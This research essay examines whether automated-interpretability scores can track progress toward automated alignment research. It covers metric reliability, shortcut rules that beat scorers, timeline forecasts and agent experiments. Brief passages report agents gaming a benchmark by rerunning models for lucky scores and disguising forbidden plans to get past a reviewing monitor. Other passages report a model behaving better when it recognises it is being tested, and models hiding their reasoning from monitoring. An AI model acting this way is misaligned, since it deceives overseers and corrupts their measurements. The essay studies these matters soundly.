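Even a shared metric is useful for a trend only if it gives roughly the same answer when nothing important has changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the labelling and scoring procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of excerpts from it, the explainer, or the wording of the finished explanation. They then checked whether the same features kept the same scores, using the intraclass correlation:

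ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance in scores between features is 0.03, and the variance in a single feature's score across repeated tests is 0.01, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count that as good and anything below 0.50 as poor. These are their results for Pythia-160M.

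| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's simulation score did not predict its score on a new random sample from the same text. Fuzzing did poorly in every row, including the last, where only the wording changed and the meaning was supposed to stay the same.

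The researchers also compared three sparse-autoencoder architectures, because studies often use these scores to decide which is best. On every metric and both models, the choices in the procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the architecture for less than 7. The architecture's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50 per cent.

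Some of the effect of the text on scores may be real, since a feature for programming terms ought to score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub code. But that can't explain why the ten best features on one general collection of web text overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict.

A trend line would use mean scores, which were steadier than the scores of individual features. Across four bodies of text, van der Ben and colleagues got mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia, and mean simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705. Detection is therefore the better candidate for a long series. But its range of 0.033 is nearly as large as the 0.04 that Paulo and colleagues gained by switching to an explainer almost nine times as large. A forecaster who didn't know that two studies had used different text could easily mistake the difference in their scores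 for the effect of a better explainer.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

In December 2026, Chen tested how high a rule could score without reading the explanation. The main test used 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In a typical run, the scorer judges the marked tokens in 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't.

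The number of marked tokens in these items reveals the answer. In an excerpt that activates the feature, the software that builds the items marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the excerpt's highest activation. In each of the other excerpts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in the activating excerpts, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30 per cent threshold, so the wrong answers have more marked tokens, 3.6 on average against 1.9 for the correct answers.

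Chen's rule accepts an excerpt if its number of marks differs from that fixed number. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of other excerpts rejected)

With 20 excerpts of one kind and five of the other, accepting every excerpt would be right 80 per cent of the time but would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The counting rule reached 0.969, and the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838.

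Chen supplies the rule with the fixed number, which helps it. In a test that Chen specified beforehand, a version that uses only the marks in a run scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The result was unclear on 27 runs for Gemma features. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them, though the rebuilt items matched the stored order in all 2,030 runs checked. The current version of EleutherAI's software has a similar fault. It marks one position in every excerpt that doesn't activate the feature and in only 4.3 per cent of those that do, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978.

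Simulation scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 excerpts so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. A "simulator" that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gets a correlation of 0.732, higher than any average simulation score in the table.

The same problem affects OpenAI's 2023 release, where each neuron's file lists the five most strongly activating excerpts first. On 400 of those neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every token after them. This rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the file, so it could not have used this rule. But the comparison shows that predictions can score as high as GPT-4's without identifying which token in an excerpt activates the neuron.

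Chen therefore splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, which measures whether the simulator picks the right tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted average activations. The terms η and η̂ measure how much of the variation in the real and predicted activations comes from differences between excerpts. A simulator that predicts only which excerpts have strong activations adds nothing to the within-excerpt part, however well it predicts the averages.

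This split also helps interpret the closest thing to a rerun of the 2023 experiment. Chen kept GPT-4's descriptions, the 400 neurons and the test text, and replaced only the simulator with Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. The average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197, but only 0.010 of that 0.037 gain came from picking the right tokens within excerpts. On a rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the activations, Jev scored lower than GPT-4 (0.074 against 0.083). Jev isn't a leading general model, and Chen didn't test any current closed language model as a simulator, so a stronger simulator might do much better. Still, with nearly everything else held fixed, the change is small compared with the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 that the table seems to show.

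As Chen notes, these findings don't show that the published rankings are wrong. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that both kinds of excerpt had matching marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently been using the labels. A published difference between two sparse autoencoders also hardly changed. Another test found no harm to the ranking of 49 features, but it may have been too weak to detect any, since it also missed a cue that Chen had planted.

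This caveat helps a researcher comparing two explainers on the same items more than it helps a forecaster. A ranking can still be correct when every score is inflated by the same amount, but a trend across papers depends on the absolute scores, which come from items that different groups built in different ways.

### Networks with nothing to explain

Interpreting a score also requires knowing what a random baseline would score. Chen cites two 2026 papers that tested such baselines. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders score close to normal even when the language model's weights are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues found the same when the feature directions are random. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 with a model whose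 weights they had shuffled.

When random networks score almost as well as trained ones, the labels can still be accurate, but the score can't show whether the network learned anything that the labels describe. If random networks score 0.70 on some metric and trained ones 0.75, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 over the years might be strong evidence that units have become easier to describe but only weak evidence that researchers understand the model better.

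*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) offers a partial remedy by measuring the units without an explainer. A judge sees four excerpts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features of a small model and were right 65 per cent of the time, with accuracy above 80 per cent on about a third of the features. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84, and two people who judged a smaller set agreed about as closely with each other.

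The intruder test separates how understandable the units are from how good the explanations are, which a normal score mixes together. If the intruder score rises from one year to the next with the same judge, the units have become easier to understand. If it stays flat while the explanation score rises, the explanations have improved. A random network could still pass the test, so it doesn't supply the missing baseline.

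*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) further divides low scores by cause. Some come from faults in the sparse autoencoder, such as a feature that responds to nothing coherent or two features that split one concept along an arbitrary line. Others come from the explainer, which may miss a shared spelling or context. The usual score does not distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues sort features by whether several explainers and metrics agree, and have people label a small set to guide the rest. They concede that explainers can share biases, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence.

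### A logistic curve through two points

Suppose that a forecaster ignores all this and extrapolates anyway. The most inviting figures are the two in Cammarata's essay, about 1.7 per cent of neurons for May 2023 and about 90 per cent of neuron poles for October 2026. A share can't pass 100 per cent, so the usual choice is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It becomes a straight line when each share p is converted to its log-odds:

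L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bt

where t is time in months. For 1.7 per cent, L is −4.06. For 90 per cent, it is 2.20. The difference is 6.25 over 41 months, so b is about 0.153 a month. For 99 per cent, L is 4.60, which is another 2.40 to go. At 0.153 a month, that takes 15.7 months from October 2026, and the line reaches 99 per cent in early 2028.

Other endpoints are just as defensible. The 2023 figure could be about 0.3 per cent, the share of neurons in the same release whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The 2026 figure could be about 97 per cent, which Cammarata gives for the smaller sets he has looked at more closely. Adding the 7 per cent of poles with two related jobs to the 90 per cent with one also gives 97 per cent.

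| Share in May 2023 | Share in October 2026 | Rise in log-odds per month | Months from October 2026 to 99% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 90% | 0.153 | 15.7 | Early 2028 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 0.195 | 12.3 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.7% | 97% | 0.184 | 6.1 | Spring 2027 |
| 0.3% | 97% | 0.226 | 4.9 | Spring 2027 |

The wait varies by a factor of three between the rows, although nothing about AI differs between them. The shape of the curve is also a free choice. A straight line from 1.7 to 90 per cent reaches 99 per cent in February 2027 and passes 100 per cent a few weeks later.

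Two observations aren't enough to show which row is right. The curve has two unknowns, a and b, so it would fit any two observations exactly, even random ones. A third observation could test it. The first row implies that about 19 per cent of neurons were interpretable in October 2024 and half by the summer of 2025, but nobody published a figure by the same measure at either date. The average of 0.61 that Choi and colleagues reported in October 2024 is a correlation and can't be converted into a share of interpretable neurons.

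A more serious problem is that the two figures use different criteria, on different models. Let c be the one-off rise in log-odds that came from changing the criterion, the subject model and the unit counted. Then

41b + c = 6.25

and the two observations can't separate b from c. If c is zero, the calculation above stands. If c accounts for half of the rise, b halves and the date moves to the middle of 2029. If it accounts for three quarters, the date is early 2032. If it accounts for everything, b is zero and the line is flat. A change of criterion raises the figure once, on the day someone adopts it, and contributes nothing to the following year.

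There is good reason to think c is large. When Cammarata retrained his image model, its legibility jumped because of changes to its design, and a model already at 99 per cent legibility can't make that jump again.

Cammarata doesn't propose any such extrapolation. He is "somewhat against" fixing one standard for all neurons, because he thinks each should be studied on its own natural range of activation. That may be sensible for someone trying to understand a network, but it also means that his 90 per cent figure wasn't designed to be the second point in a series.

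### The goal changed as well

Over the same period, two of the largest interpretability teams dropped the goal that the early scores were meant to measure progress towards. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, though it doesn't rule out that this would work with more time and investment. The team would instead work on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and judge itself by *proxy tasks*, objective tasks on which success would be evidence of progress towards that aim.

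Part of the reason was the team's experience with metrics. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Nanda and colleagues later felt that they had learned little in the first six months about whether sparse autoencoders could give an interpretable account of any activation, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

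*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example of the new approach from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising an evaluation from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda cites this as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The result was useful for safety, but it would not have changed the share of labelled neurons.

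A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason is that what newer models write reveals less about their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The natural language autoencoders of May 2026 suit this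 purpose, but their main score, the fraction of variance explained, has no counterpart in the 2023 work on neurons.

Meanwhile, Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic were returning to single neurons, so the field was moving in several directions by late 2026. This affects extrapolation in two ways. If the teams with the most resources work on something else, the share of explained neurons may level off for reasons unrelated to difficulty. And if the share does reach 99 per cent, it will have met a target that two of the main teams no longer use to measure success.

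### A measurement that would make a series

A valid series would need a fixed set of tasks that researchers rerun on every new explainer. The subject models, the parts to be explained, the text, the tools, the time limit and the grading would all stay the same. Researchers would record the explainer's release date with each result and have people do a sample of the same tasks with the same tools.

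The study by inneratom-ai, which applied one sparsity limit to 23 models, shows the value of holding a criterion fixed. It varied the models being studied. A similar series for explainers would keep the studied model fixed and vary the AI that studies it.

Tan and colleagues' search for features is the easiest place to start a series, because they have already run ten agents on the same 20 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. These are fair comparisons between successive models, although agents' scores varied a good deal from run to run and each pair again provides only two data points. Rerunning the tasks on the models of late 2026 would add a third.

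Labelling tasks would be cheap to repeat. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave in 2024, checking labels for 1,000 features by detection would cost about $6 with an open model as judge. If the change in score from one explainer to the next has a standard deviation of 0.2 across features, the standard error of the average change is 0.2 / √1000 ≈ 0.006. That is small enough to detect the 0.04 gain from a much larger explainer in 2024, if both explainers get the same features and excerpts. Agents cost far more per explanation, so a series for them would have to use fewer tasks and accept wider margins of error.

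Each rerun should include the controls that earlier studies lacked. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the real explanation beats the best rule that ignores it and a shuffled explanation does not. Jev passed this test on 49 features when Chen cut the excerpts at random points, with a correlation of 0.331 for the real explanations and 0.013 for shuffled ones. A network with random weights would provide a baseline. Several random samples of text would show how much the average varies by chance, as the stability check proposed by van der Ben and colleagues is meant to do.

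The answers also have to stay out of the explainers' training data. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have studied only a few circuits thoroughly, so evaluations based on them are especially vulnerable to memorisation and overfitting. Small transformers with circuits known in advance partly avoid this problem, because researchers can produce new ones of similar difficulty and keep them private.

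Comparing scores over time requires a judge model that stays the same. Closed models can become unavailable, and Chen had to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash after Google retired it. An open model can serve as the judge for as long as someone keeps the weights. Keeping the old explainers matters too, because without them nobody can check whether a new score reflects a better model or a change in the software.

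The subject models will eventually have to change, because few people will care in 2030 how well an agent explains GPT-2. The series can continue through that change if researchers test both the old and new explainers on both the old and new subject models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 2023 procedure finds 2 per cent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL and 40 per cent in Qwen3-32B, while the 2026 agents find 20 and 90 per cent by the same criterion. The better explainer then adds 18 percentage points on GPT-2 XL and 50 on Qwen. There is no single way to divide the rise from 2 to 90 per cent between explainer and subject model, but the four figures together would show how much each contributes in each setting. So far, only results for the 2023 procedure on GPT-2 XL and the 2026 agents on Qwen3-32B have been published, and they use different criteria.

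Fixed tasks also have drawbacks. Labelling had reached about human level on detection by 2024, so a series made only of easy labels would be flat from then on. The series would need tasks that current agents mostly fail, such as finding a hidden goal without the training data. Researchers could also choose the wrong tasks. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. A fixed set would measure how quickly AI improves at the kinds of interpretability that researchers could specify when they wrote the set, and an agent that found a better way to divide up a network might get no credit for it.

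## What the series can and cannot say about dates for automated alignment research

Nobody had built such a series by December 2026, but several companies and forecasters had published dates for automated research or for interpretability itself. Nearly all of those dates were based on other evidence, and only one had arrived.

### Published dates and how they turned out

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, until July 2027, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the full account of the experiment with nine copies of Claude.

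In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two new targets that he thought plausible, an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes the company's definition of the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month.

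In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was slower. He would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called the situation a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

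The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its dates several times a year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's later milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, is reached when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this later milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

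Thomas Kwa described a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model in an informal research note published in February 2026 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. This version predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

| Milestone | Who set the date, and when | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly human-level automated alignment researcher | OpenAI, July 2023 | July 2027 | Pending, team dissolved |
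| Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | Anthropic, April 2025 | 2027 | Pending |
| AI research intern | OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | Pending |
| 99 per cent of AI research and development | METR researcher, February 2026 | About 2032 | Pending |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (one median) | Pending |
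| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | Pending |

OpenAI set and defined the intern target itself, and also judged whether it had been met. Its claim to have met the target is believable, because by then agents at Anthropic had done several days' worth of well-defined research in published experiments. But such an intern meets only the least demanding of the three definitions of automated research, in which AI does well-specified tasks that people choose.

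Judging by the published audits, Anthropic's 2027 goal looks hard to reach. Without access to the training data, a single agent found a planted goal in at most 15 per cent of runs, and the best tool in AuditBench reached 58 per cent when allowed ten guesses. Both studies used auditors several models behind the best available in December 2026, so a repeat might go much better. There is also no obvious way to confirm success outside such tests, because nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has.

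The forecasters' record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario their group published in 2025. Quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that estimate to 75 per cent. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Then the November forecast moved ahead of the scenario, mainly because of one new input. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that percentage applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a speed-up of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. METR also said that it would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3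 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80 per cent, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. The forecast may be right, but its date is not firm, because an estimate this uncertain can move it by a year or more.

Of these forecasts, only Amodei's uses interpretability results as evidence. He cites the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the use of AI to label them, the first circuits and the audits by human teams. None of these gives a rate of progress, and he doesn't derive 2027 from them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the AI Futures model originally used METR's measurements of coding ability, and that two alternatives to these have since been added, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers and AI companies' revenue. Interpretability could in principle correct a forecast built on coding data, but whether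 it can in practice depends on what one can infer from it.

### Extending the trend

METR's *time horizon* is the kind of measure a forecaster needs to extend a trend. It is the length of tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR originally found that it doubled every seven months. After an update in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

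If growth stays exponential, the waiting time until some milestone is

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

Suppose the current horizon is one sixteenth of a working year (an invented figure) and an automated coder needs a horizon of one year. The horizon must then double four times, which takes 16 months at four months per doubling. If the coder needs a horizon of three years, it takes 5.6 doublings, or 22 months. If each of those doublings takes 5.5 months instead of four, the wait is 31 months.

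Kokotajlo changed these choices in April 2026. He lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. In the example, these changes move the date 15 months earlier. At the time, his group considered time horizon the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

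Automated interpretability is in a worse position on both counts. It has no agreed rate of growth. In the logistic example, the same two observations were consistent with reaching 99 per cent as early as 2027 or never. It also has no set level required for automating alignment research. Nobody has argued that agents able to correctly state the main function of 99 per cent of a model's neurons could therefore do 30, 60 or 90 per cent of alignment research, and there is no obvious way to calculate the share.

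The history gives a rough test of whether matching people at labelling means AI will soon take over interpretability research. AI had roughly matched people at labelling by October 2024. Over the following two years it took over only part of the research, as agents learned to design and run experiments but people still decided what to study.

The record does support the weaker conclusion that automation has progressed, since agents in 2026 carried out more of the research steps than GPT-4 did in 2023. That change doesn't depend on comparing incompatible scores, and it makes a forecast of no further progress hard to defend. But the order in which steps were automated doesn't tell us when the next one will be. Automation took about three years to go from hypothesis to test design under one set of conditions, and we can't estimate from that how long it will take to reach choosing good questions.

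### From general capability to interpretability skill

If interpretability skill follows general capability, a forecaster could skip the weak interpretability series and use the much larger body of evidence about AI as a whole. The rank correlation of 0.80 between general ability and skill at finding features supports that link, but it came from four models and could easily be chance.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which seemed to be a strong new input for this approach. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. A lower loss means better predictions.

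*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. In a fit using a line with one bend, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year (a factor of e^0.022) before the bend and about 17 per cent a year (e^0.156) after it.

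Predicting a date for automated interpretability from this requires assuming that the faster fall will last, that it brings a matching rise in general capability, and that interpretability skill rises at the same pace.

The steep fall in loss might not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simpler explanation than AI speeding up its own development: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The loss would then fall steeply only until the backlog ran out. It would drop by 0.31 over two years at 0.156 a year, but by only 0.18 if it returned to the old rate after the first year. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

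Part of the bend could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artefact, though he notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

The second assumption fails in both directions. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes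 the same point about loss in general. Conversely, loss fell sharply in 2026 without an equally sharp rise in capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

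Automated interpretability went from GPT-4's one-line neuron labels to agents that audit whole models during the years when OpenAI's loss curve was flat, which is a problem for forecasting interpretability from loss. Many of those agents ran on Claude, so OpenAI's curve is not the right one for them, but the progress clearly didn't depend on a steep fall in OpenAI's loss.

Capability indices would be a better predictor than loss, and they began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found this acceleration on most of the measures it examined, but not on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. The paper suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setting. The same could be true of interpretability. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a clear right answer,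 so if it is driving the acceleration, performance on tasks without one could lag behind the index.

People also disagree about whether AI caused the more recent speed-up at Anthropic, and the November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 depends on that speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Training for reasoning explains the first doubling, and nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't also explain the second, a year later. If it does, Anthropic's faster progress is weak evidence about agents doing research.

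I expect better general models to be better interpretability agents on the whole, and the comparisons of successive models in SAEScientist-Bench tend to support this.

The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published loss or index values alongside interpretability scores for enough models to estimate how much the scores change with either one. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore can't be converted into a number of months.

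### Reasoning from bottlenecks

A different approach starts from the work itself and asks how much faster the whole would go if AI sped up one part. Let p be the share of working time that goes into that part and s the factor by which it speeds up. The rest takes as long as before, so

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose labelling takes 30 per cent of a research group's time and becomes 100 times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 70.3 days, with 70 for everything else and 0.3 for labelling, which is a speed-up of about 1.42 times. Making labelling instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 1.43.

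| Share of the work affected (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how interpretability researchers divide their time. The share would be smaller for alignment research as a whole. If interpretability were a fifth of the field and labelling were 30 per cent of that, p would be 0.06 and the largest possible speed-up would be about 1.06.

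This inference uses the series' measurements better than the other two do, because the price and speed of labelling improved far more than its quality. It explains how labelling could become thousands of times cheaper without transforming the field. But the formula omits several factors, which don't all shift its result in the same direction.

Cheap labour changes which projects people attempt. Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by hand would take 27 years of staff time, and no group did it before 2024. Transluce did it for about $21,000. For a project that consists almost entirely of labelling, p is close to 1 and the speed-up is very large. A formula based on how researchers previously divided their time omits the value of such projects, because they were impractical and nobody spent time on them.

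Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the speed-up. If checking adds a share v of the original project time, the denominator becomes (1 − p) + p/s + v. With p at 0.3, s at 100 and v at 0.1, the speed-up falls from 1.4 to 1.2. With v at 0.3, it disappears. Bai and colleagues' human assessors took 2.2 hours to check each interpretability project, which is a small share if the project would have taken a person a month but a large one if it would have taken a day.

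Output in one part of the work can also grow faster than output overall. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In another of METR's notes, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

The formula converts the share of work that is automated into a speed, but a forecaster still has to estimate when that share will rise, so none of this produces a date. The formula is a good reason not to infer fast alignment research from fast labelling, but it is not evidence that people will keep doing the other 70 per cent for long.

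### Agents against measurable alignment failures

Experiments in which agents do alignment research are better evidence than any of these inferences. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. Each team had up to 48 hours.

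For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0.34, compared with 0.6 for a method that closes 0.6 on each.

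On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the failure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the improvement varied a lot. Agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, but runs on flattery with the full set-up closed only 23 to 29 per cent.

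For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the human figure was 20 per cent.

The comparison reflects how the people and the agents worked more than which were better researchers. People had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so noise inflates it. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. This noise can't explain a gap as large as 85 against 20, but repeated trial and error can explain much of it. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so their early proposals were generally no better than that idea.

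Trial and error is still useful at this price. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

A smaller experiment came closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, where a model has to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

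The study's safeguards had gaps. The check that a method preserved general ability allowed a drop of about 11 points, and the small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods the study reports came from a confirmed case, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

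### Choosing between research proposals

In Chen's study, people had already decided what to work on and how to measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge such decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, experienced researchers scored them, and models were then asked which of two proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

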